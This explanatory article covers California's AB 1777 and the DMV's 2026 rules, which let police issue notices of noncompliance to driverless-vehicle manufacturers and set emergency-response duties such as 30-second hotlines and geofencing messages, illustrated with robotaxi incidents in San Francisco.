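# California AB 1777 and the DMV rules for citing driverless vehicles

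## Why police could not ticket a driverless car, and the law passed in 2024

Under California's Assembly Bill 1777 (AB 1777), a police officer who sees a car break a traffic rule while driving itself can report the violation to the company behind the driving system. The law also gives companies that run cars with no human operator inside duties toward police, firefighters and dispatchers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 27 September 2024, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the implementing rules on 28 April 2026, and these provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. The officer's report, formally a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", carries no fine and does not go to traffic court, though press reports often speak of "tickets" or "fines" for robotaxis. The bill's author had planned for driverless cars to receive ordinary tickets, but the legislature dropped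 that plan a week before the final votes.

### The permit system

California allows self-driving cars on its roads by permit. In 2012, Senate Bill 1298 allowed testing on public roads under certain conditions. The DMV followed with rules for testing with a driver in 2014 and rules for driverless vehicles in April 2018, according to an analysis of AB 1777 by the Assembly Committee on Transportation (2024).

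Under the Vehicle Code, an "autonomous vehicle" is one that can drive itself without active human control or monitoring, at levels 3 to 5 of the scale published by the engineering body SAE International. A vehicle with only lane keeping, adaptive cruise control or similar aids does not qualify. A driverless vehicle is an autonomous vehicle operating with no human operator inside. The code defines the "manufacturer" as the company that built the self-driving system into the vehicle, so the robotaxi company Waymo counts as a manufacturer even when another firm made the car.

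A manufacturer needs a testing permit, which lasts two years, to try its vehicles on public roads and a deployment permit, which does not expire, to offer them to the public. An applicant for deployment must define the vehicle's operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather in which it may drive itself, and must itself certify that the vehicle can follow the rules of the road. The company needs another permit from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. By the committee's count, 36 companies could test with a driver in April 2024, six could test without one, and only Waymo could charge fares.

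### A ticket needs a driver

A moving violation is an offence committed by driving, such as running a red light. California law penalises the human driver, so it has no one to penalise when the driver's seat is empty. The officer has to present the ticket to a human driver, who then collects "negligent operator" points, which affect insurance rates and can lead to licence suspension. A driver who ignores the court faces additional fines, then licence suspension or collection through wages, tax refunds and bank accounts.

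Section 38750 of the California Vehicle Code, reprinted in the California Legislature's *Autonomous vehicles* (2024), defines the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody sits there, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". For a robotaxi, that could mean a technician at the depot, the company, or conceivably the passenger who starts the ride. The section did not say that this operator is responsible for traffic offences. The Assembly committee described it as an open question whether the San Francisco Police Department could cite a driverless vehicle for a moving violation and, if so, whom it would cite.

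San Francisco's police chief, Bill Scott, told his officers in an internal memo that they could not issue a citation for a moving violation by a vehicle in driverless mode. Reporters obtained the memo for NBC Bay Area's *Driverless cars immune from traffic tickets in California under current laws*. Officers were to write up the facts in an incident report instead, according to Highways News' *Driverless cars in San Francisco “can’t be ticketed”*.

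Other states had already closed this gap by specifying who could be cited. Texas changed its transportation code in 2017 so that the owner of a driverless car counts as its operator and can be cited without being in the vehicle. In Arizona, the owner could also be cited. California's difficulty therefore came from the wording of its own code. Chris Ludwick, Waymo's product management director, told NBC Bay Area that the company did everything it could to ensure good driving whether or not police had jurisdiction, and that a single improvement reaches the whole fleet.

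### Parking tickets went out all along

Driverless cars could still get parking tickets. According to Planning Magazine, a moving citation goes to a driver, but San Francisco can ticket the vehicle itself for illegal parking.

San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, with fines totaling $957,008, or about $115 each, according to Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026). Electrek's figures came from Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026), which used data from the city's transportation agency and counted 4,178 tickets in 2025 and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026. The weekly average rose from roughly 80 to roughly 145 as the fleet grew. Waymo received 589 tickets in all of 2024.

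Waymo's most common offence was stopping in spaces reserved for particular vehicles, such as tour buses, which drew 2,038 tickets (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*). A single address near Pier 39 accounted for 577 of them. Waymo says it pays through a city programme for fleets. These fines are unrelated to AB 1777.

### The incidents behind the bill

San Francisco complained mostly about driverless cars that stopped or drove where they should not. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the Public Utilities Commission to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially across the city. Its letter described 911 calls about driverless vehicles blocking traffic lanes for anywhere from minutes to hours. Some callers reported erratic driving, and others described motorists driving on the sidewalk to get around a stalled car. The authority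 thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, since most stops happened late at night, when few people were around to notice. The stops it knew of were concentrated on downtown streets, transit routes and the streets with the worst injury records.

The state had little data of its own to compare with the calls. DMV rules required only holders of testing permits to report collisions and disengagements, which occur when the self-driving system hands over control or shuts off. A company running a commercial service under a deployment permit did not have to file these reports.

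The Assembly committee's analysis also describes several more serious cases. Vehicles had driven away from police officers who had stopped them. In June 2023, a car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary and Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, stopped in the middle of a road and blocked emergency vehicles on their way to a mass shooting. In August 2023, within a week of Cruise winning approval to operate for profit in the city, another of its cars collided with a fire truck that had its emergency lights on. The DMV took no formal action over possible permit violations, but Cruise voluntarily halved its San Francisco fleet after talks with the department. The analysis covers these incidents briefly and doesn't include the companies' side.

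Darius Luttropp, the San Francisco Fire Department's deputy chief of operations, told senators in June 2024 that its members had filed almost 100 written reports of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency work in 2023 (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Transportation*, 2024). He said crews could not tell whether a stationary car was about to move, and that a firefighter sometimes had to stand in front of one to hold it in place. Dispatchers who called the companies' first-responder lines had reached voicemail.

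The best-known case came on 2 October 2023, when a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Later that month the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing an unreasonable risk to public safety. It also accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging, but Cruise denied withholding it.

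The suspension showed that the DMV could act drastically, but it gave police no way to ticket a robotaxi they saw run a stop sign. Withdrawing a permit was also the department's only sanction, which the committee called an "all-or-nothing" approach.

### From citation to notice

Phil Ting, a Democratic Assembly member from San Francisco, introduced AB 1777 on 3 January 2024. The first version only stated an intent that a driverless car that broke the Vehicle Code would incur fines and points "in the same manner as a human driver", and that the permit holder would pay, according to the drafts and analyses collected in CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024). In April, Ting's office still promised citations "just like a human behind the wheel" in its press release *Asm Committee To Consider Ting’s Legislation to Strengthen Public Safety*.

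Under the version of AB 1777 that reached the Assembly committee on 22 April 2024, the manufacturer would get the ticket if the driver's seat was empty or if someone sat in it while the self-driving system was engaged. The person in the seat would get the ticket only if the system was off. The permit holder could contest the citation. After a conviction, the manufacturer would have 60 days to fix any technological error that had caused the violation.

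The committee approved the bill 15 to 0, but its staff had doubts about what a citation would achieve:

- Moving violations bring points, and it was unclear how a point could apply to an autonomous vehicle.
- Manufacturers had already certified that their vehicles could follow every rule of the road, so any citable offence would in theory prove a breach of the permit.
- The text did not say what would happen to a company that missed the 60-day deadline.

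In June, Senator Bob Archuleta asked whether a company would get three strikes, or four, before it had to take its vehicles off the road. Ting replied that the bill had no strike system and that one would suit the technology poorly. He reasoned that a software fault, unlike a human driver's mistake, affects every car in the fleet, so a company could get three strikes in one day. He wanted to cite companies and give them time to correct the fault. He added that if the DMV saw a dangerous pattern, it could pull a company's permit immediately, as it had with Cruise.

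The California Legislature removed the two parts of the April scheme at different times. Under the bill's text of 6 August 2024, officers could still cite the manufacturer, and could now do so by mail, but the 60-day repair duty was gone. Amendments on 23 August replaced the citation with a notice of noncompliance, which is an officer's report of an alleged violation that the manufacturer must pass on to the DMV. Under the law as signed, a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and there is no set penalty.

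The courts had asked for a change of this kind. On 2 August Jasperson (2024), writing for the Judicial Council, which runs the state's courts, told the Senate Appropriations Committee that the traffic-court plan was "not operationally viable". He argued that traffic penalties are designed for individuals. A manufacturer might never see the citation before the court began proceedings for failure to appear or pay, and enforcement tools such as licence suspension and wage garnishment did not clearly apply to a company. The courts would be left with unpaid fines on their books. He also argued that criminal courts were too slow to protect safety, because the violation comes from a malfunction that would continue until the company learned of it. The council had been talking with Ting's office, the California Highway Patrol and the DMV about an administrative process that the DMV would run. On 28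 August, five days after the amendment, the council withdrew its opposition.

According to the Senate's floor analysis, the amendments came "at the request of the Administration" of Governor Newsom, but Ting defended them as his own choice. He told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that tickets would have become a cost of doing business for billion-dollar companies and that the plan was legally unworkable. "I am not doing this so I can fine the companies," he said, adding that he wanted the DMV to have the data.

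Points and licence suspensions do not carry over to a fleet, and nobody in the debate explained how they could. The worry about unpaid fines is less convincing for a company like Waymo, which the DMV knows how to reach and which pays thousands of parking tickets. Jasperson partly conceded this, since he thought the DMV was likely to hold accurate details for fully autonomous fleets, though less likely for other vehicles with autonomous features. Texas and Arizona had put liability on the owner, and California could probably have collected fines from robotaxi companies. But Ting doubted that fines of ordinary size would have changed how the cars drove, and his doubt is hard to dismiss.

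### Supporters, opponents and the vote

The amendment changed who opposed the bill. On 12 August the listed opponents were the Judicial Council and industry: Tesla, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, the California Trucking Association and three developers of self-driving technology. The companies had publicly objected more to required equipment than to tickets. Renée Gibson of the industry association told the Senate committee that vehicle design was a federal matter and that the timetable was too short. Tesla warned of "a second set of road rules" and of cybersecurity risks. Streetsblog California's *Legislative Update* (2024), which was unsympathetic to the industry's complaint, reports that its representatives also accused the legislature of bypassing the DMV's rule-making. Waymo took no clear side in the record, and CalMatters lists its position in April as indeterminate.

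By 29 August the industry association was the only industry group still listed as an opponent, and the other opponents were labour and consumer groups. The Teamsters, who represent commercial drivers, had opposed the bill in June as too weak, and now called the amendments a step "significantly backwards". They wrote that a person who drives down the wrong side of the road can face a misdemeanour or felony charge, while an officer who saw a robotaxi do the same could only issue a notice. They cited a Waymo filmed driving the wrong way in San Francisco that weekend. Consumer Attorneys of California moved from support to opposition. The California Professional Firefighters also opposed the bill, but the San Francisco Fire Department, the city government and its transportation agency stayed in favour. The emergency provisions, which mattered most to them, had survived largely intact.

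Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors and a persistent critic of the driverless-car industry, told Mission Local that it was "kind of crazy" for machines to get better treatment than people. But he also said that any report to the DMV was progress in an industry that kept its data secret.

In the Assembly's final analysis, legislative staff noted that the bill's new text did not say what would happen to a company that received a notice or failed to forward it. They suggested that the DMV ask the legislature for power to fine companies, much as the state fines drivers. The Senate's analysis described a shift from punishing violations to informing the DMV of them, and observed that the DMV "has not been an active regulator" in this field.

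The Assembly had passed the citation version 72 to 0 in May. The Senate passed the amended bill 23 to 9 on 30 August, and the Assembly accepted the changes 41 to 1 the next day, with the smallest possible majority of its 80 members. Ting's press release that day, distributed by Publicnow (2024), said the bill would let police "cite vehicles" and called the notice a "citation". Some of the later talk of tickets may well come from that release.

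The legislature considered three related bills in the same session. AB 2286, by Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, would have required a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles heavier than 10,000 pounds. Newsom vetoed it, citing draft state regulations for heavy vehicles, as Land Line's *California governor signs into law rule on autonomous vehicle violations* (2024) reported. He had vetoed a similar bill the year before. AB 3061, by Matt Haney, would have required manufacturers to report collisions, traffic violations and disengagements to the DMV, and fined companies that withheld data. It cleared the Senate Transportation Committee in June and was pending in Senate Appropriations in August. SB 915, by Dave Cortese, would have required robotaxi services to get local authorisation before operating in a city. It was pending in the Assembly Transportation Committee in June. AB 1777 includes neither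 Cortese's local authorisation requirement nor Haney's reporting requirement.

### A law without rules

Police still could not ticket driverless cars after Newsom signed AB 1777. The law's section on notices could not take effect until the DMV issued regulations, and the legislature had set no deadline for them.

On the night of 26 to 27 September 2025, a year after AB 1777 was signed, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over and found no driver (ABC7 News, *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn*, 2025). They did not write a ticket. The department explained in a post, quoted by Newsday (2025), that their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'". The officers could not issue a notice of noncompliance either, because the DMV did not adopt its rules for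 another seven months and police could not use them until 1 July 2026.

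## How an officer issues a notice of noncompliance

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) created the notice of noncompliance by adding Section 38752 to the Vehicle Code. The section had no effect until the DMV wrote rules for it, and the legislature left the department to decide how an officer gives the notice to a company when no one is in the car.

### From draft to rule

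The DMV published its proposal on 25 April 2025, seven months after Newsom signed the bill. The California DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) covered section 38752 and the sections on permits and emergencies. The notice rules were a few paragraphs in a package that also allowed heavy driverless trucks on the roads and changed what companies must report. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the DMV received 80 written comments in the first round, which closed on 9 June, and heard 30 people at a hearing in San Francisco the next day. It revised the text twice, took further comments in December 2025 and in January and February 2026, and adopted the rules on 28 April 2026.

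Manufacturers objected that the first draft started their deadline for passing on a notice when the officer issued it, without explaining how the notice would reach them. A notice sent by post could arrive late. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked that notices be sent electronically to both the DMV and the manufacturer, and that deadlines run from receipt.

The California DMV agreed to count from receipt. It also specified where in the car the form goes and added a procedure for violations where the officer doesn't stop the vehicle. Each manufacturer now has to give its address in its First Responder Interaction Plan, which explains to police and fire crews how to deal with its driverless vehicles. The DMV told the alliance that officers may also submit notices electronically, but the adopted text mentions only a copy provided at the address in the plan.

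A California Highway Patrol lieutenant also commented within a week of publication, and the San Francisco Police Department did so on 9 June in a joint submission with the city's transport agency and fire department. The DMV later made the notice form, OL 325, easier to fill in at the roadside. It replaced the engineering term "Fall Back Ready User" with "Human Driver", and "Not present in the vehicle" with "No Human Driver". Officers must now give both the road and the GPS coordinates, so the DMV can tell exactly where the incident happened.

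The DMV rejected several proposals that would have made a notice more like a ticket. Two members of the public wanted a "strike system", and the Teamsters wanted penalty points. The DMV answered that strikes belong to a "driver centric enforcement model" and that it preferred to judge the safety of the whole system.

Consumer Attorneys of California asked the DMV to name the permit holder as the vehicle's legal "driver". The DMV replied that its rules already make the manufacturer responsible, partly because the notice goes to the manufacturer. This only partly answers the request, because receiving a notice doesn't make a company the legal driver.

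### What the officer writes

Section 228.42 of the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* covers the procedure for vehicles on a deployment permit, and a parallel section, 227.68, covers vehicles on a testing permit. Since 1 July 2026, any peace officer, including city police, sheriff's deputies and the Highway Patrol, may issue a notice for an alleged violation of the Vehicle Code or of a local traffic ordinance adopted under it. These grounds are broader than those in the DMV's press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which mentions only moving violations.

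An officer must have observed the violation to issue a notice, so a passenger's complaint or a bystander's video does not seem to be enough, though the DMV can make its own inquiries about such reports. The California City Transportation Initiative, which represents city transport officials, asked the DMV to require manufacturers to also report citations from automated enforcement systems, but Section 228.42 does not require this.

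An officer can issue a notice even if the driving was not dangerous. Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load*, a legal summary of the first draft, linked notices to driving that an officer reasonably viewed as a "clear or potential danger or risk of injury to others". In the adopted rule, that test applies only to whether the officer may request priority review, which shortens the manufacturer's deadline.

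On form OL 325 the officer must give at least six items:

- confirmation that the self-driving system was engaged
- the alleged violation
- the date
- the time
- the location
- the vehicle's licence plate number

The first item matters because the notice procedure applies only while the car is driving itself. If the driver's seat is empty, the officer can usually assume it is, although a remote employee may sometimes be driving. It is harder to tell when someone is sitting at the wheel.

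An earlier draft of the rules would have helped officers by requiring a system status indicator that first responders could read from outside the vehicle. The DMV dropped this requirement after manufacturers objected that vehicle equipment is a federal matter, and kept only the indicator inside the cabin that the Vehicle Code already required. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, called the deleted wording "common sense language" and argued that nothing in the law required its removal. A separate 2025 state law, Senate Bill 480, allows but does not require manufacturers to fit turquoise lamps that show when the system is engaged.

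### Where the form goes

Under the rules, an officer who stops the car must state their name and department and follow section 2806.5 of the Vehicle Code, which deals with telling a driver the reason for a stop. The officer may also tell the company's remote operator that a notice is coming, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to manufacturers. The officer then leaves the form in the car with the registration and insurance papers. The First Responder Interaction Plan shows where these are. If the company has sent someone to the scene, the officer may hand the form to that person instead.

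If the officer does not stop the vehicle, they must provide one copy of the notice to the DMV and another to the manufacturer, at the address in the plan, within 72 hours of the incident.

The DMV therefore hears directly from the officer only when there was no stop. After a stop, section 228.42 does not require the officer to send the DMV anything, so the department depends on the manufacturer to forward a form that may be lying in an empty car. The DMV accepts that a manufacturer that never receives a notice has no duty to report it, but it expects companies to keep their contact details accurate and the place for the form accessible. A company will normally know that police have stopped one of its cars, so a lost form should be rare in a robotaxi fleet. But section 228.42 does not define receipt, and it is unclear whether the deadline starts when the officer puts the form in the car or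 when an employee finds it.

### The manufacturer's deadline

The manufacturer has 72 hours from receipt to submit the notice through the DMV's website using an electronic template, or 24 hours if the officer has marked the form for priority review. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can face action against its permit.

Under the statute, the 72 hours run from when the notice is issued. The DMV could change this because section 38752 also allows "a timeframe otherwise determined by the department". How much the change matters depends on whether the officer stopped the car.

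If a driverless car runs a red light at 8 a.m. on a Monday and the officer who sees it cannot stop it, the officer has until 8 a.m. on Thursday to provide the two copies. If the manufacturer receives its copy right at that deadline, it must report to the DMV by 8 a.m. on Sunday, 144 hours after the violation, or by 8 a.m. on Friday, 96 hours after the violation, under priority review. The report could come even later if mailing the letter on Thursday is enough to meet the officer's deadline, because the manufacturer's time would not start until the letter arrived.

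The DMV does not need to wait six days for the company's copy to receive a report of a car running a red light, because it should already have the officer's copy by Thursday. Counting from issuance would have left the company no time to send its copy if the officer had filled in the form on Monday morning and the manufacturer had received it on Thursday morning.

The manufacturer can receive the notice through an employee at the scene within minutes of a stop. Its report is due three days after it receives the notice, or one day after with priority review.

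### What data the DMV can demand

The notice itself contains little more than the officer's allegation. The California DMV may require the manufacturer to add technical information about how the vehicle's sensors were working, along with audio and video from the start of the stop until the officer has finished and the company has the notice. It may also ask for:

- the vehicle's speed and acceleration
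- the braking and steering commands that the self-driving system gave
- plots of the distance and speed difference between the vehicle and other relevant objects
- camera footage that shows how the system tracked those objects

Much of this list repeats the DMV's rule on collision reports. It even refers to objects "in the collision path", which fits an illegal U-turn poorly. The period for audio and video is also odd, because it starts with the stop, after the violation is over. The DMV can still ask for other data, because the rule presents these items only as examples. With the steering and braking commands, the department could see whether a car failed to detect a red light or detected it and drove on, which an officer at the kerb cannot know. But the manufacturer does not have to send any of this data with the notice. The DMV has to ask for it, and this part of the rule sets no deadline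 for an answer.

### Cars with a person at the wheel

AB 1777's emergency duties apply only to manufacturers of vehicles that operate without a human operator inside, but Section 38752 covers every autonomous vehicle from level 3 up. A level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, while a person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over when the system signals. If the car speeds with the system engaged, an officer can issue a notice to its manufacturer. The driver of a car with only driver assistance still gets an ordinary ticket.

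The procedure suits privately owned cars less well than robotaxis. The California DMV says the notice goes to the manufacturer, not the "end user", its term for someone who owns or leases the vehicle. But after a stop, the officer leaves the form with the registration papers, which in a private car belong to the owner. Section 228.42 does not require the owner to forward the form to the manufacturer, whose deadline starts only when it receives the form.

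Section 38752 also does not specify whether the officer may ticket the person in the driver's seat as well. Under the citation plan that the legislature dropped, the manufacturer would have received the ticket whenever the system was engaged.

### How a notice differs from a ticket

A notice records what an officer believes happened. Under section 38752, it creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest "the nature or occurrence" of the violation. The manufacturer could argue, for example, that the light was still yellow or that an employee was driving. Neither section 38752 nor section 228.42 provides a hearing for such a dispute or specifies who decides it.

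The California DMV blurred the difference when it announced that police could now "cite AV companies". For the same red light, a human driver and a manufacturer face quite different consequences:

| | Ticket to a human driver | Notice to a manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Yes, if the driver is found guilty or pays without contesting | None |
| Points | "Negligent operator" points, which can lead to licence suspension | None |
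| Court | Traffic court | None; the notice goes to the DMV |
| Record | A conviction goes on the driver's record and can affect insurance rates | The DMV receives the notice, but the rules do not require it to publish it |

A notice of noncompliance may never lead to a finding on whether the violation occurred. A driver who gets a ticket pays it, is convicted or is cleared, but a manufacturer that gets a notice has no fine to pay and no court in which to dispute it. The number of notices is therefore a count of alleged violations, not proven ones. How useful the notices are depends on whether the DMV looks for patterns in them and uses its powers over permits.

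Outsiders may find it hard to check whether the DMV does so. The California City Transportation Initiative asked the DMV to publish the notices, or at least to share each one with the city where the incident happened. The DMV said it was exploring ways to share relevant information, but that this was outside the scope of the rulemaking.

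## Emergency calls, control of the vehicle and geofencing messages

A notice of noncompliance can reach the DMV days after a violation, too late to help a fire crew blocked by a driverless car. AB 1777 added section 38751 to the Vehicle Code to cover emergencies. Since 1 July 2026, manufacturers have had to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds and send their fleets away from an emergency when an official tells them to. Any "emergency response official" can use these provisions, including dispatchers, peace officers, firefighters and ambulance crews.

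### Thirty seconds to reach a person

AB 1777 requires a manufacturer to keep a dedicated emergency telephone line open, at no cost to public agencies, whenever one of its vehicles is on a public road. A remote operator must answer within 30 seconds, so a recorded greeting or the voicemail that San Francisco's dispatchers reached in 2023 would not be enough.

The statute requires this operator to have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads". The matching certification, in section 228.08 of the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, only mentions awareness of "the autonomous vehicle". Nobody can follow hundreds of cars at once, so presumably the operator must be able to look up the position and status of whichever car the caller means.

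Each vehicle must also have a two-way voice device that lets officials standing near it reach a remote operator within 30 seconds of making a request. The April 2024 version of the bill would also have required the device to show, from at least 100 feet away, that the vehicle was disabled and would not move. Fire crews had complained that they could not tell whether a stationary car was about to move, but the enacted law does not include this requirement.

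The 30-second limit applies to how long an official waits for a person. Section 38751 sets no deadline for moving the car out of the road. According to Conklin (2026), companies also had no duty to send anyone to the scene. Conklin wrote the article, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, for the state's league of cities, which was campaigning for a stricter law.

### Who can move the car

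The law lists three things that the remote operator must be able to do:

- immobilise the vehicle
- allow an official to move it
- make it move as the official directs

The statute joins these with "or", so a manufacturer could argue that one of them is enough. That would defeat the purpose, since a car must be able both to stop before it drives over a fire hose and to move out of an ambulance's way. The DMV's rules repeat the "or". The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, whose standards for remote staff also apply to deployed vehicles, adds that the option of letting an official move the car applies only if the car has an override system. Remote staff must also obey police during a traffic stop and may not move the vehicle unless an officer directs it.

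An override system lets someone physically present move the vehicle, for example with the steering wheel and pedals. If a vehicle has one, the manufacturer must give police and firefighters access to it in an emergency and train them to use it. Section 38751 does not require an override, so a crew facing a car without one depends on the remote operator or a tow truck. The right to access and training covers only "law enforcement and firefighters", so a paramedic who works for a private ambulance company can call the remote operator but has no right under this section to use the override.

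The statute requires manufacturers to review the training regularly, and the DMV's testing rules require a review at least once a year. Applicants for a driverless testing permit must list the agencies they have trained and when they trained them. The First Responder Interaction Plan must also explain how to approach the vehicle safely, check whether it is driving itself and get it out of the road.

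### A geofencing message from start to finish

An emergency geofencing message is an official's instruction to a manufacturer to keep its vehicles out of a defined area. A city emergency department that wants to start sending these messages notifies each manufacturer separately, because section 38751 does not create a shared channel. The manufacturer then has 30 business days to provide whatever is needed for the department to send messages and the company to receive them. A department that asked on 1 July 2026 could have waited until mid-August.

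Later, a building catches fire. At 5:32 p.m. a dispatcher sends the manufacturer a message by any commonly available method, giving the location as an address, an intersection or coordinates. The message must include an initial duration, say two hours, based on "a reasonable assessment of the emergency". If the manufacturer receives the message immediately, it has until 5:34 p.m. to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

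The two-minute deadline applies to the manufacturer's order to its fleet, and Section 38751 does not set a time by which every car must be gone. A car that is stalled or boxed in by traffic could still be inside the zone after two minutes, and the company would still have met its deadline. The California DMV's April 2026 press release described a stricter duty, under which any vehicle inside the zone "must exit" and no others may enter, but the adopted rules only require the manufacturer to "issue direction to its fleet".

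If the fire is still burning after two hours, the dispatcher can extend the closure. If it is out after 30 minutes, the dispatcher does not have to tell the manufacturer, although the April 2024 version of the bill would have required that notice. The earlier version would also have allowed messages about construction zones and planned events. The enacted law allows them only in an emergency, defined as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that demands immediate action, so a city cannot use one to clear a marathon route.

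### Which vehicles the section covers

As enacted, section 38751 applies only to manufacturers of vehicles that operate with no human operator inside. This resolves an objection from staff of the Assembly Committee on Transportation, who said the April 2024 version would have required Mercedes-Benz to provide an emergency line and a voice device for a level 3 car, even though a person at the wheel could do everything the remote operator could.

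Commercial vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more are exempt from some of the duties:

| Duty under section 38751 | Driverless car | Heavy driverless truck |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency line answered within 30 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Two-way voice device | Yes | No |
| Access to any override, and training | Yes | No |
| Certification before the DMV renews, reinstates or expands a permit | Yes | No |
| Geofencing messages | Yes | Yes |

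The DMV's rules separately require the First Responder Interaction Plan for a heavy truck to include the 30-second telephone line.

The exemption does not cover heavy passenger vehicles, so all five duties would apply to a driverless 12,000-pound shuttle bus that meets the code's definition of a passenger transportation vehicle. But the DMV's list of certifications applies only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds, so the rules do not appear to require the bus's manufacturer to make the certification that the statute requires.

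The statute covers both testing and deployment permits. An applicant for a driverless testing permit makes nearly the same certifications as an applicant for deployment, and again at each renewal. The geofencing item in the testing rules also mentions vehicles with a test driver, so a company that tests these as well as driverless vehicles apparently must certify that it will redirect both, which is more than section 38751 requires.

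### Could federal law override these duties?

The committee's staff warned in April 2024 that federal law might override all the safety features in the bill. Where a federal motor vehicle safety standard is in effect, any state standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance must be identical to it. But the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the federal standards, had not imposed any safety requirements specific to autonomous vehicles.

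Most of section 38751 concerns how a company staffs its telephones and directs its fleet, not how it builds a car. The requirement for a two-way voice device is probably the most open to challenge because it concerns equipment, and under section 38750, NHTSA regulations prevail over conflicting provisions of the state's autonomous vehicle law. If a court struck down one duty, the others would survive because AB 1777 also added a severability clause.

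Federal officials and lawmakers took up the problem of robotaxis blocking emergency crews in July 2026. NHTSA warned robotaxi companies to keep their vehicles out of first responders' way and wanted changes by the end of the month, according to KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). The warning is not a safety standard and does not displace state law.

On 28 July Representative Kevin Mullin of San Mateo unveiled the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that the bill would create standard procedures for companies whose vehicles encounter emergency crews at fires, crashes and road closures. Supporters said it would set nationwide standards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).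 If Congress passed such a law, its effect on section 38751 would depend on whether it let states impose stricter duties.

### Enforcement between permit applications

The committee also objected that the DMV could enforce the duties only when a company renewed or expanded its permit. Since deployment permits do not expire, a robotaxi company that stayed within its existing territory might never have to certify anything.

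The enacted law still ties certification to renewal, reinstatement or expansion, but every covered manufacturer has had to meet the duties since 1 July 2026. The California DMV's deployment rules also let it suspend, revoke or restrict a permit at any time if the manufacturer breaks any of their provisions.

A remaining weak point is that the deployment rules present most of the emergency duties as things to certify in an application, and a company with an older permit may not have filed one since July. The rules list violations of section 38750, but not section 38751, as grounds for suspending a deployment permit, although they list both as grounds for refusing an application. A manufacturer that answered its emergency line late could try to argue that it had broken the statute but not the rules.

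A growing company probably could not rely on the argument for long, because a manufacturer has to file an amended application, with the new certifications, before it adds territory, a type of road, a vehicle model or hours of operation.

### The December 2025 blackout

A power outage severely tested San Francisco's emergency contact with Waymo six months before the duties took effect. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to parts of the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. The agency filed it with the Public Utilities Commission on behalf of itself and the police, fire and emergency management departments.

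Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder line 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, an average of about five minutes each. The city says they spent most of that time on hold, though it could not document this in detail. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. Dispatchers were also handling about 40 percent more 911 calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to driverless cars.

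The fire department recorded three incidents in which Waymo cars interfered with its work. At the substation, firefighters had to move a car to make room for more crews. Elsewhere, a disabled car stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called Waymo at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when its field team would arrive, and the ambulance was 40 minutes late.

The third incident involved an early form of geofencing, the "avoid the area" messages that San Francisco was already sending companies. The city sent two about a fire near Grant Avenue, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., but a Waymo car still blocked a fire crew heading to the fire. A dispatcher called at 5:43 to have the car removed and was still on hold at 5:53. The filing does not specify whether the car entered the area after the message or was already stuck there. If it was stuck, an order to the fleet within two minutes would not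 have moved it.

Waymo disclosed that 829 of its cars were operating in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. and had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. It said that 96 percent ended when the car drove on, so as many as 64 may have needed someone to retrieve the car. The city could not check where the cars had stopped or for how long, because Waymo claimed confidentiality for its detailed reports to the commission.

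Waymo apologised at a later hearing before city supervisors and said a surge in remote assistance requests had delayed its hotline responses, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The company also told the San Francisco Chronicle that its co-chief executive had been in contact with the mayor and that it had learned from the outage, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

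Section 38751 has no exception for such a surge. A company now has to staff its emergency line for a day when hundreds of its cars need help at once, and a long wait for a remote operator would break the 30-second rule. The ambulance might still have been late, because someone had to move the car and the law sets no deadline for that.

### Evidence since July 2026

Section 38751 does not require manufacturers to report how quickly they answer calls, how many agencies have enrolled or how many geofencing messages they receive, so figures on all three are hard to find. The DMV does require regular reports of immobilised vehicles, which may show where cars get stuck but not how long a dispatcher waited on the phone.

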